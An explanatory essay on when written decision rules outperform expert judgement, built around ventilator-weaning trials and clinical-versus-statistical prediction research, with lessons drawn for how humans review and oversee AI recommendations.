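# When codified decision rules beat expert judgement, and what this means for human oversight of AI

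## What is being compared when a rule is set against an expert?

A codified rule is a decision procedure written down in advance, so that the same inputs give the same decision whoever applies it. Expert judgement is a decision that a trained person reaches by weighing the information without a fixed formula. Psychologists have compared the two for decades, mostly by checking which predicts more accurately. Researchers in intensive care medicine have run a rarer kind of comparison, in which they assigned some patients to a written rule and others to their physicians' judgement, then measured how the patients fared. Most of these trials concern weaning, the process of taking patients off mechanical ventilators.

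The ventilator trials bear on human oversight of AI, in which a person can review, change or stop what an AI recommends or does. A qualified person may catch the AI's errors, but may also replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. We need to know when a human expert improves outcomes, when the expert worsens them, and how to arrange oversight in each case. The trials are an imperfect guide, because nobody wrote down the procedure by which a neural network reaches its answer. Still, a physician who is told that a patient has passed a protocol's tests, and must decide whether to act on that, is in much the same position as one who reads an AI's recommendation.

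### Too long on the ventilator, or too short

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tube that runs from the mouth into the windpipe. Inserting the tube is called intubation, and removing it is called extubation. *Weaning Patients from the Ventilator* (McConville and Kress, 2012) reports that almost 800,000 hospital patients a year needed a ventilator in the United States, not counting newborns. The machine keeps patients alive while their lungs recover, but it also does damage. *Bridging the Gap* (Panzuti, Pisani and Nava, 2025) lists pneumonia, injury to the windpipe, the sedatives that many patients need to tolerate the tube, and weakening of the diaphragm because the ventilator has been doing that muscle's work.

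Taking patients off the ventilator too soon is also dangerous. Among patients who meet every criterion and pass a test of unaided breathing, 10 to 20% still need the breathing tube put back within hours or days, and Panzuti and colleagues put mortality in this group at 20 to 50%. Some of these patients would have died anyway, but the link between needing the tube again and lower survival seems to hold however severe the original illness was.

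Delays in weaning patients from ventilators are common. In *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries*, Pham, Heunks and colleagues (2023) followed 5,869 patients who had spent at least two days on a ventilator. The median wait between meeting basic criteria for weaning and the first attempt was one day, but 22% of the patients who ever had an attempt waited five days or more. Not all of that delay was error, because the criteria covered oxygen, pressure and drug doses but deliberately left out consciousness, so some of the waiting patients may have been too sedated to try. They may also have been given more sedation than they needed. Cruder evidence also suggests delay. According to Panzuti and colleagues, about half of the patients who pull out their own tube don't need it put back.

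McConville and Kress explain that a team that tries hard to shorten ventilation will probably have more failed extubations, while a team that tries hard to prevent failed extubations will keep some patients on the machine longer than necessary. No policy avoids both errors, so a rule's writer and a physician at the bedside both have to choose how to balance them, whether or not the physician would describe it that way.

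### Who decides, and by what steps

Weaning trials compare a rule with usual care, in which clinicians decide as they normally would, and normal practice varies a great deal. Rose, Blackwood and colleagues (2011), in *Decisional responsibility for mechanical ventilation and weaning*, surveyed nurse managers in 586 European intensive care units. Nurses and physicians jointly judged whether a patient was ready to start weaning in 85% of units, and whether to take the tube out in 71%. But physicians alone judged readiness to wean in 8 of the 12 Greek units, compared with 4 of about 115 in the United Kingdom. A trial that favours a rule over usual care therefore shows only that the rule did better than usual care at the hospital where the trial ran.

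A protocol is a codified rule for patient care, carried out by staff or by a machine. One of the better documented weaning protocols comes from a trial at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, which Krishnan, Moore and colleagues, in *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, published in 2004. Nurses and respiratory therapists (specialists who run the breathing equipment) took each patient through these steps:

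1. **Daily screen.** Staff went down a list of reasons to wait. Some were yes-or-no items, such as unstable heart disease, paralysing drugs, or no cough reflex. Others were numerical limits, such as 140 beats a minute for heart rate and 92% for the oxygen saturation of the blood.
2. **Breathing index.** Staff divided the patient's breaths per minute by the average size of a breath in litres. A patient who takes 25 breaths a minute of 0.4 litres scores 62.5, and one who takes 36 shallow breaths of 0.25 litres scores 144. A score of 105 or less sent the patient on to the next step.
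3. **Spontaneous breathing trial.** The patient breathed for an hour with little or no help from the ventilator. Staff ended the attempt if, for example, heart rate rose by 20 beats a minute and stayed up, blood pressure swung too far, or the patient became markedly distressed. A patient who failed went back on the ventilator until the next morning.
4. **Extubation.** Staff told the physicians that the patient had passed, and a physician gave the order to end ventilation.

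Other protocols follow the same outline with different numbers. The Baltimore screen capped the pressure that the ventilator holds in the lungs between breaths at 5 centimetres of water, while the later *Frequency of Screening and SBT Technique Trial* allowed up to 10. Breathing trials now last from 30 minutes to two hours. Many hospitals also check cough, secretions and alertness before removing the tube. McConville and Kress describe a study of 88 patients who had all passed a breathing trial. Every patient with a weak cough, heavy secretions and poor mental status needed the tube put back, compared with 3% of those with none of these problems.

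*AARC Clinical Practice Guideline* (Roberts, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024), written for American respiratory therapists, suggests that staff do not need the breathing index to decide who is ready for a breathing trial. *Comparison of Spontaneous Breathing Trials in Clinical Practice* (2025), a survey of 26 American institutions, found the index still in 61.5% of their protocols. That was less than a year after the guideline, so it may only show that hospitals are slow to update their protocols.

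Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki (2011) point out in *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* that ordinary protocols are often too loose to settle what to do for a particular patient, so clinicians who follow the same document still act differently. They reserve the term "explicit protocol" for instructions detailed enough to remove this variation, such as raising the oxygen supply by 10% if oxygen saturation is below 88%. By that standard, the Baltimore protocol was only partly explicit. Two nurses will agree on whether an index is above 105, but they may not agree on whether a patient is in "marked distress". The protocol also left room for physicians' discretion, since one item on the daily screen was whether a physician had forbidden the screen.

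Physicians in that trial could also bypass the protocol by extubating a patient on their own judgement or by withdrawing the patient altogether, as they did with 10 of the 154 protocol patients. Each decision that replaced the protocol's recommendation was an override. Overrides can speed up extubation as well as delay it. McConville and Kress set out standard criteria for starting a breathing trial, then write that "we routinely break these rules" when the underlying disease is improving. Their example is a patient with a bloodstream infection who still needs a drug to maintain blood pressure, but in falling doses. A cautious team would wait until morning. McConville and Kress would start a breathing trial at 8:00 in the evening and, if it went well, remove the tube at 8:30. They believed their approach led to fewer complications, but said that no randomised trial had tested it.

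### Three different contests

A rule can beat an expert in at least three senses, and it can win in one sense and lose in another.

| Question | Study that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Whose predictions are more accurate? | Researchers collect forecasts from the rule and the expert for the same cases and check both against what happened |
| Whose decisions give patients better outcomes? | A randomised trial in which one group receives care by the rule and the other receives usual care |
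| Does an expert who sees the rule's output improve on it? | An experiment that compares the rule alone with the expert who has seen its output, ideally with a third group in which the expert works unaided |

Prediction is the easiest to study, because no patient's treatment has to change. The breathing index predicted fairly well in its original study. According to McConville and Kress, 78% of patients who scored 105 or less went on to pass a breathing trial, and 95% of those who scored higher failed. To compare the index with experts, researchers would also need physicians' forecasts for the same patients. Such comparisons in many fields have usually found statistical rules at least as accurate as the experts.

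Accuracy alone does not determine what happens to patients. The index forecasts the result of a 30-minute test that staff could simply run, so even a good forecast may add little. Decisions also depend on how much weight the physician gives each kind of error. A physician who predicts just as accurately as the rule but dreads reintubation will keep patients on the ventilator longer. Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, argue that clinicians cannot know whether using a prediction rule will help or harm until someone studies its effect on care. Such studies are scarce. A systematic review, *Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care*, included only 18, covering 14 rules.

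Weaning is an exception to this scarcity. Cochrane's *The usefulness of weaning protocols*, a 2014 review, pooled results from 17 trials with 2,434 patients and found shorter ventilation under protocols on average, though the results were inconsistent across trials. However, these trials test a whole package. A hospital that adopts a protocol gets both the thresholds and a nurse or therapist whose job is to look at every patient every day. Either could explain why patients come off the ventilator sooner. A trial of protocol against usual care cannot separate the two, so it doesn't show that the protocol predicts better than an attentive physician.

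The trial that did most to launch weaning protocols compared physicians who received the result of a breathing test with physicians who did not. In *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients capable of breathing spontaneously*, Ely, Baker and colleagues (1996) randomised 300 patients, all of whom staff screened daily. In the intervention group, patients who passed the screen had a two-hour breathing trial, and staff notified the physician when a patient completed it successfully. Ventilation was shorter in that group. Attending physicians made every clinical decision in both groups, so the result does not show that a rule outperformed them, though it is easy to misread that way.

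So Ely and colleagues showed that physicians do better with the protocol's output than without it, but not that the physicians added anything to the protocol. Testing that would have required another group, in which every patient who passed was extubated automatically, without a physician's decision. Few hospitals would run such a group, for understandable reasons, but it is the one that matters most for AI oversight. In AI research, the corresponding terms are "AI alone", where the system's answer is final, and "AI-assisted", where a human gives the final answer after seeing the system's. An experiment that only compares AI-assisted physicians with unaided ones can show that the AI is useful to them, but not whether their review makes the AI's answers better or worse.

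### Three jobs under one name

"Oversight" is about as ambiguous as "beats". It covers at least three jobs, and intensive care units have examples of each.

A person may have to approve every case. Jouvet and colleagues call this an open loop, in which the computer displays a recommendation and nothing changes until a caregiver accepts it. The expert can then catch errors, but every patient has to wait for the expert. Krishnan and colleagues saw a small delay of this kind. Nurses whose patients had passed the one-hour breathing trial were often reluctant to interrupt the physicians' morning rounds to ask for the order, and physicians who were interrupted tended to put the decision off. The last breathing trial before extubation ran for a median of 3.0 hours in the protocol group, compared with 1.6 hours under usual care. Krishnan and colleagues considered the difference clinically unimportant,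 which is probably right for a ventilator.

Alternatively, the system acts by itself and a person steps in on exceptions. Jouvet and colleagues call this a closed loop. The software changes the ventilator's settings without approval, but only within the ventilator's alarm limits, and stop rules interrupt it in specific situations, such as when sensor data go missing. One device can combine this with case-by-case approval. SmartCare/PS, a commercial weaning system, reduces the ventilator's support step by step and starts the breathing trial without approval. When the patient passes, it only displays a recommendation to end ventilation, and a clinician decides. Supervising the automatic part takes a different skill from approving the end of ventilation, because the clinician usually has nothing to do and must notice when to step in.

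The remaining job is to monitor the system as a whole rather than decide individual cases. This means collecting the recommendations, refusals and outcomes over many patients, looking for patterns, and changing the rule if it is at fault. Jouvet and colleagues wanted every refusal of a computer's recommendation to be recorded and an expert team to analyse the records. They noted that the commercial systems they described in 2011 had no such reporting. Even a skilled physician can't do this work at the bedside, because one person sees too few cases. Of the 10 patients whom physicians withdrew from the Baltimore protocol, three died before leaving intensive care. Ten patients are too few to show whether the physicians had spotted a danger that the protocol missed, or whether the withdrawals made any difference.

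## Why do statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts?

A statistical rule is a codified rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction by arithmetic, such as adding up test scores. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a formula or a trained clinician combines the same facts into a more accurate prediction. Either could use any kind of fact, including test scores and a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn".

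Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared statistical rules with expert judgement. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of them. In one, from 1943, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades. The formula used an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

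A 1941 study tested a scale that combined 30 ratings of people with schizophrenia to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the ratings were impressions, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Psychiatrists' impressions evidently contained a good deal of usable information, and the staff lost much of it when they combined the impressions in their heads.

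### How often the rules win

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard count, pooled studies of health and human behaviour and found rules about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of 136 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinician. A win required a difference about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Other analyses of the same studies put the rules' share of wins as low as 33% and the clinicians' as high as 16%. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), had similar results. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that 52% of the 48 comparisons in that meta-analysis favoured statistical methods, 38% were ties and 10% favoured clinicians.

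Rules beat experts about half the time and seldom lose. Grove and Meehl wanted to count ties in the rule's favour too, because a clerk with a formula costs less than a case conference. That is reasonable when all the facts are already in a file, but less so when a physician has to examine the patient anyway to supply them.

Meehl was not neutral, but most of the studies gave the clinicians an advantage, because they had all the information the formula used and more. In no study did the formula have more information than they did. Training and experience made little difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is evidence against the view that meeting the person gives the expert an edge. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some area in which clinicians reliably did better, but the eight studies in the clinicians' favour had nothing obvious in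 common.

### The cost of inconsistency

People often reach different conclusions when they see the same facts twice. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each judged 861 psychiatric patients, all diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire.

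For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. The resulting formula was a model of the psychologist, built without any information about the true diagnoses. The models still generally predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists did. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis, and their models' predictions 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

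A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a psychologist has a settled way of weighing the scores, and that ratings made strictly in that way would correlate 0.50 with the diagnosis. Suppose also that these ratings would have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 4 points. Tiredness and distraction then add random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The squares of independent spreads add up, so the ratings that the psychologist actually gives have a spread of √(16 + 9) = 5 points. The errors spread the ratings out without bringing them any closer to the truth, so the correlation shrinks in proportion:

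0.50 × 4/5 = 0.40

A formula fitted to enough of these ratings averages out the errors and recovers the consistent weighting of the scores, which brings it back to about 0.50.

Goldberg's real figures break down in much the same way. The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnosis. The typical psychologist's model correlated 0.68 with that ideal sum, so its correlation with the diagnosis was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's ratings correlated only 0.77 with the model, and multiplying by that as well brings the figure down to 0.24. The psychologists actually reached 0.28 because they also picked up a little real information that no weighted sum could capture, but this was still below the models' 0.31.

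Averaging is another way to remove random error. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation rose to 0.35. A model of this average did no better, at 0.33, as one would expect if the models' advantage came from removing random error that averaging had already removed.

In these data, though, inconsistency explains the smaller part of the gap between the psychologists and a formula. Making the typical psychologist perfectly consistent raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, but a crude formula that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. The best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Most of the difference between 0.31 and 0.44 comes from using the right scores. Practice didn't close the gap either. Grove and Meehl report that judges in a related study by Goldberg saw the right answer after each of 861 profiles and still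 did not come close to a simple formula with four equally weighted scores.

Grove and Meehl call Goldberg's effect small but robust, since it had appeared in 15 studies of various tasks. They also doubt that copying an expert's weights offers any special advantage, because equal or even random weights often predict about as well. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas with such weights outperform clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes. Careful weighting helps somewhat, but a simple rule can compete with an expert as long as it uses the right variables and treats every case alike.

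### What scoring by averages guarantees

Recht argues that the terms of the comparison nearly guarantee that statistical rules win. In Meehl's version, there are only a few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and predictions are scored by their average performance over many cases. Recht shows that the best predictions under those conditions are always statistical.

His argument starts by sorting people into groups with identical data. A method that uses only the data has to make the same prediction for everyone in a group, so its score for the group depends only on that prediction and on how often the outcome occurs there. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 30 of them will reoffend if released. Someone who predicts that none will reoffend is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who picks out 30 as dangerous, with nothing in the records to tell them apart, will on average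 be right for 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, or 58 in all. If the task is to state a probability, scored by squared error, the best answer for each prisoner is 30%.

The best rule depends on how decisions are scored. Suppose that releasing a prisoner who reoffends is three times as bad as refusing parole to one who would not have reoffended. Releasing all 100 now gives a total penalty of 30 × 3 = 90, and refusing all 100 gives 70, so the best rule is to refuse everyone, even though the records and the reoffending rate are the same as before. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Once people have agreed how to score decisions, the best decision follows mechanically, so the difficult judgement is in choosing the score.

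The proof applies only to the best predictions in hindsight, when the rate in every group is known. A real formula has to estimate those rates from earlier cases, and Recht lists many ways to do that badly, such as using too few facts, or so many that no stable pattern emerges. The proof also doesn't establish that experts fall short of the ideal. An expert who had learned the right rates and applied them consistently would predict as well as the formula, and it takes evidence like Goldberg's to show that most don't. Nor does the proof cover experts who know more than the formula. Experts usually did know more in the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, so their failure to outpredict the formulas there is an empirical finding about people that doesn't follow from the proof.

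Outside Recht's conditions, the case for the rule weakens in different ways:

- **Open-ended questions.** "What is wrong with this patient?" has no short list of answers whose frequencies anyone could count. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for such questions.
- **Facts that no machine can read.** Somebody has to look at the patient and decide whether to record "marked distress", as in the Baltimore weaning protocol. The expert then works as an instrument that feeds the rule. Recht notes that this limit is receding, since language models can now process detailed health records.
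- **A future unlike the past.** Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly because accuracy decays. Medical risk scores, according to Recht, may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician's habits come from the same outdated past. They have a point, but a physician can hear about a new treatment on Monday and allow for it on Tuesday, while a formula stays as it is until someone revises it.
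- **Goods that the score leaves out.** A patient might prefer the risk of a second intubation to another day on the ventilator. A rule scored only on failed extubations takes no account of that.

Some clinicians object more broadly that averages are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer by imagining someone who is forced to play Russian roulette but can choose between a revolver with one of six chambers loaded and a revolver with five loaded. Nobody would be indifferent, even though the player will pull the trigger only once. The example shows that statistics can guide a single decision, but it doesn't address Recht's worry about what the score omits.

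### Broken legs

Meehl gave the best-known example of a case in which an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The 84% estimate is now far too high. In a broken-leg case, the expert knows a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. Each such fact is rare, but Grove and Meehl accept that there may be many different ones, which together affect a sizeable group of patients.

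Grove and Meehl nevertheless argue that clinicians see far too many "broken legs", or special facts that seem to justify overriding the formula. When clinician and formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any overall difference must come from the cases in which they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they rarely do. Grove and Meehl think the comparison with a real broken leg makes clinicians' exceptions look more reliable than they are. Anyone can see a hip cast and predict how it will affect a person's evening plans. A parole board that senses something special about a prisoner is usually unsure of both the fact and its effect. Board members are also likely to remember the hunches that proved right.

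Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this argument. Clinicians sometimes depart from a formula deliberately, because they have spotted something, and sometimes without noticing, because they are inconsistent or weigh the evidence poorly. The deliberate departures could be right more often than not, but so outnumbered by the accidental ones that their benefit doesn't show in clinicians' overall accuracy. In that case, telling clinicians to stop making exceptions would lower their accuracy, because they would give up the deliberate departures and keep making the accidental ones. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinicians follow the formula by default and overrule it only in clear-cut cases. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this, although anyone with a record of past overrides can calculate whether the overrides helped.

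Some facts that a rule misses can easily be added to it, unlike the broken leg. McConville and Kress were persuaded to break the usual criteria by falling drug doses, which are common in intensive care and easy to write down. If the two physicians are right about such patients, the protocol should include a line about falling doses, so that patients benefit whichever physician is on duty.

### When experience produces skill

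Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition when he began working with Gary Klein, who studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreements and found few. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a real chance to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he could tell who would do well. The feeling persisted even after results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

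One of their examples of real skill comes from neonatal intensive care, where nurses could identify infants who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a set of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then built a course to teach the signs to new nurses. Because much of the nurses' intuition had now been written down, a rule could use it too.

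This is in some tension with Grove and Meehl, who looked for areas where clinical judgement beat formulas and found none, perhaps partly because the two traditions measure different things. Klein's colleagues often identify experts by their reputation among peers, and they compared the nurses' judgement with a blood test, not with a formula that used the same signs. Fire commanders may well be superb, but few studies have compared their judgement with a formula's predictions for the same fires.

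Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that physicians will learn to avoid weaning patients from ventilators too early much better than they learn to avoid weaning them too late. A physician who removes a breathing tube too early usually finds out within days, when the patient needs it back. But a physician may never find out about waiting too long, because a patient who could have come off the ventilator yesterday looks like one who only became ready today. This experience would teach physicians to be more cautious even if they were already cautious enough.

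### Diagnostic rules against physicians

Much of the older evidence comes from psychology, where feedback is poor. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers only medical diagnosis, and its results are less favourable to rules. It includes 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and appendicitis, with 46 comparisons between a rule and physicians. It compares how many patients each method classified as free of the disease, and what share of those patients had it.

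In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the physicians missed a similar share of cases. The rule missed a smaller share in 2 and a larger share in 8. It never both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients. Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to where each method drew the line between sick and healthy. A rule designed to avoid missed diagnoses will miss few but send many healthy people for tests. The first pair of rows below shows this trade-off in a study of blood clots in the lung. The other rows come from studies in which physicians could see the rule's result and overrule it.

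| Suspected condition | Who decided | Patients cleared | Share of cleared patients who had the disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clot in the lung (8,138 patients) | Physicians | 67% | 3.0% |
| | Rule alone | 24% | 1.3% |
| Clot in a deep vein (1,002 patients) | Physicians with the rule | 21% | 1.4% |
| | Rule alone | 50% | 1.4% |
| Appendicitis (830 patients) | Physicians with the rule | 63% | 0.0% |
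| | Rule alone | 66% | 4.6% |

These results conflict with Grove and colleagues less than they seem to. Ties are common in both reviews, and a single accuracy figure can hide a trade of one kind of error for another, which Sanders and colleagues were looking for. In most of their comparisons, the physicians also recorded their findings on a structured form, a kind of codification that may have improved their judgement. The evidence is weak, however. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. In many of them, researchers worked out the rule's answer afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule.

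Only five of the 46 comparisons tested a rule alone against physicians who had seen a rule's result, and the five results conflict. In the appendicitis study, surgeons with access to the score missed no cases, while 4.6% of the patients the score alone would have cleared had appendicitis. But the diagnosis came partly from the operations the surgeons chose to perform, so a patient whose mild appendicitis settled without surgery could have been counted as healthy. In the study of deep vein clots, the physicians missed about 3 patients and the rule alone missed about 7, but the physicians ruled out clots in roughly 290 fewer people.

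## Did weaning protocols get patients off ventilators sooner than physicians did?

Weaning protocols shortened ventilation by about a quarter on average, according to *Protocolized versus non-protocolized weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Blackwood, Burns and colleagues, 2014), the full report of the Cochrane review. Three American trials published between 1996 and 2000 supplied about 40% of the patients. In all three, physicians kept more control than the phrase "protocol versus physician" suggests, and much of the time saved seems to have been time patients would otherwise have spent waiting for someone to act.

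### Telling physicians who was ready

Ely and colleagues worked in a medical and a coronary intensive care unit at an 806-bed American university hospital. Both groups had a daily check of oxygen level, ventilator pressure, breathing index, cough, and whether the patient needed more than minimal sedation or blood pressure drugs. Only the intervention group then had a two-hour breathing trial. Rubenfeld (1997), in *Weaning Physicians from Weaning*, reports that when a patient passed the trial, an investigator personally told the physician that the patient had an 85% chance of staying off the ventilator for 48 hours.

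The intervention group spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator and the control group 6 days, even though the intervention patients were sicker. After passing the daily check, patients took a median of one day to come off the ventilator in the intervention group and three in the control group. Medians don't subtract exactly, but these figures suggest that both groups took roughly three days to pass the check, so practically all the time saved came after patients had passed it.

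Complications affected 20% of the intervention group and 41% of the control group. This difference overstates the gain in safety, because one of the four complications Ely and colleagues counted was spending more than 21 days on the ventilator, and time on the ventilator was already the main result.

Physicians had the final say in both groups. Those in the control group could have ordered the same two-hour test on any morning, but many evidently didn't, and their patients waited. Rubenfeld credited the result to "a telephone call" and thought units that already tested patients routinely might gain less.

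Prompt attention is the simplest explanation, but the call also gave the physician new information. Blackwood and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians tended to underestimate a patient's chance of coming off the ventilator successfully. A physician who privately put the chance at 50% and then heard "85%" may have made a better decision as well as a faster one. Ely and colleagues supplied the test, the reminder and the forecast together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Separating them would require another group of physicians who heard only that the patient had passed the daily check. For human oversight, though, the trial already shows that experts can do much better without being overruled if someone brings them the right case at the right time.

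Rubenfeld also saw a problem for later research. If researchers carefully screen patients on a new monitoring device every day as part of a trial, but not the comparison patients, the device will seem to shorten ventilation even if it is useless.

### Handing the weaning to nurses and therapists

Kollef, Shapiro and colleagues (1997), in *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation*, went further and had nurses and respiratory therapists carry out the weaning itself. They randomised 357 patients in two medical and two surgical units at two teaching hospitals. The medical director of each unit wrote its protocol, and staff had a month to learn it. All the protocols began with similar tests of readiness, but then they diverged:

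- Two units used a spontaneous breathing trial.
- One unit lowered the pressure with which the ventilator assisted each breath, in steps of 2 centimetres of water.
- One unit cut the number of breaths that the machine delivered by two a minute at a time. When the patient needed four or fewer, staff turned the rate down to zero for 30 to 60 minutes before removing the tube.

Physicians weaned the control patients by their own judgement. They also heard before staff began weaning a protocol patient, and could change the plan.

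The median time on the ventilator was 35 hours with the protocol and 44 hours without it. Statistical support for this difference is borderline. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Another, which gives more weight to early differences, gave 0.024. Hospital death rates were similar, at 22.3% with the protocol and 23.6% without it.

Relias Media's summary of the trial, *Weaning By Protocol is Safe and Effective*, gives average ventilation times of about 69 hours with the protocol and 102 hours without. These are well above the medians because a few patients stayed on ventilators for a very long time. Weaning began after an average of 40 hours in the protocol group and 58 hours in the control group, so about 19 of the 33 hours saved came before weaning started. As in the trial by Ely and colleagues, much of the benefit came from starting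 sooner with patients who were ready. The method of weaning seemed to matter less. Within each type of unit, medical or surgical, the two methods in use gave similar times, although Kollef and colleagues had not designed the trial to compare them.

Physicians overrode the protocol in about a dozen patients (7%). Half of these overrides delayed weaning and half sped it up, so the physicians were not simply more cautious than the rule. A dozen cases are too few to show whether the overrides helped.

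The results also varied between units. According to Relias Media, two of the four units accounted for the significant difference, and in one of those the protocol patients were less severely ill at the start. In another unit, patients spent longer on the ventilator with the protocol, 48 hours compared with 40. Nurses in that unit already did much of the weaning before the trial, so the protocol may have added little.

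*Protocol weaning of mechanical ventilation in medical and surgical patients* (Marelich, Murin and colleagues, 2000) reported the largest reduction of the three. The study used the same protocol for medical, surgical and trauma patients at one university hospital. Nurses and respiratory therapists screened patients twice a day. Patients ventilated for less than 72 hours went straight to a 30-minute breathing trial, while staff first reduced the ventilator's support in steps for the rest. Staff told the physician when a patient passed the breathing trial. Median time on the ventilator was 68 hours with the protocol and 124 hours without it, and deaths and failed attempts to end ventilation were similar in the two groups.

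Physicians on the medical unit weaned control patients by their own judgement, but the trauma and surgical service already had a printed standard approach. Physicians there reduced support in a set order and then ran a breathing trial, and only the decision to remove the tube was left to their judgement. Blackwood and colleagues report a statistically significant reduction in ventilation time only on the medical unit. This fits the idea that a protocol adds little where physicians already follow a routine, but the evidence is weak because the protocol's true effect could be the same on both services even if only one result was significant.

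It is also not entirely clear which patients were analysed. The abstract gives 385 patients, but Blackwood and colleagues list 335. The trial by Marelich and colleagues scored 5 out of 10 in PEDro, a database that rates the quality of trials. It lost points for inadequate follow-up and for not analysing every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to. If 50 patients did drop out, and the two groups lost different kinds of patients, the comparison would be less fair than the randomisation suggests.

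### The average across 17 trials

Blackwood and colleagues pooled 17 trials, with 2,434 patients, from North and South America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Staff carried out the protocol in 13 trials and a computer did so in four. Not every trial measured every outcome. The confidence intervals below give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Trials | Protocol compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
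| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total time on the ventilator | 14 | 26% shorter | 13% to 37% shorter |
| Time from readiness to end of ventilation | 8 | 70% shorter | 27% to 88% shorter |
| Stay in intensive care | 9 | 11% shorter | 3% to 19% shorter |
| Stay in hospital | 5 | 1% shorter | 9% shorter to 10% longer |
| Odds of needing the tube again | 11 | 26% lower | 56% lower to 23% higher |
| Odds of dying in hospital | 8 | 4% higher | 18% lower to 32% higher |

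The reductions in time are measured by the geometric mean. Most patients spend a few days on a ventilator, but some spend weeks, and their times dominate an ordinary average. To calculate a geometric mean, researchers average the logarithms of patients' times and convert the result back into hours or days. The geometric mean reflects proportional changes across all patients more than hours saved in the longest cases. For example, if three patients spend 1, 4 and 16 days on the ventilator, the ordinary average is 7 days and the geometric mean is 4 days, the cube root of 1 × 4 × 16. If a protocol cut the longest stay from 16 days to 8 and changed nothing else, the ordinary average would fall by 38% but the geometric mean by only 21%.

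Blackwood and colleagues found that time on the ventilator was on average 26% shorter with a protocol than with usual care (a difference of −0.30 on the logarithmic scale, and e^−0.30 = 0.74). For a typical patient, that means about 71 hours instead of 96. When they repeated the analysis with ordinary averages, ventilation was shorter by 20 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 35 hours.

The trials disagreed about the size of the benefit by more than chance would explain. Statisticians measure such disagreement by taking the gap between each trial's result and the pooled result, squaring it, and dividing it by the variance that they would expect in that trial from chance alone. The sum of these figures over all the trials is called Q. If chance were the only reason for the differences, Q would average one less than the number of trials, or 13 for 14 trials. I² is the share of Q above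 that level:

I² = (Q − 13) / Q

Blackwood and colleagues found an I² of 67% for total time on the ventilator, which corresponds to a Q of about 39. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in results therefore reflected real differences between the trials. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how large those differences were. A set of very large trials can have a high I² even when their results are close together.

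Blackwood and colleagues looked for the cause of the variation between trials by splitting them into groups. Protocols shortened ventilation by 47% in surgical units, 29% in medical units and 21% in mixed units, but hardly at all in neurosurgical patients. Chance alone would not easily produce differences this large between types of unit, but much of the variation remained unexplained. Splitting the trials by whether staff or a computer carried out the protocol did not explain it either.

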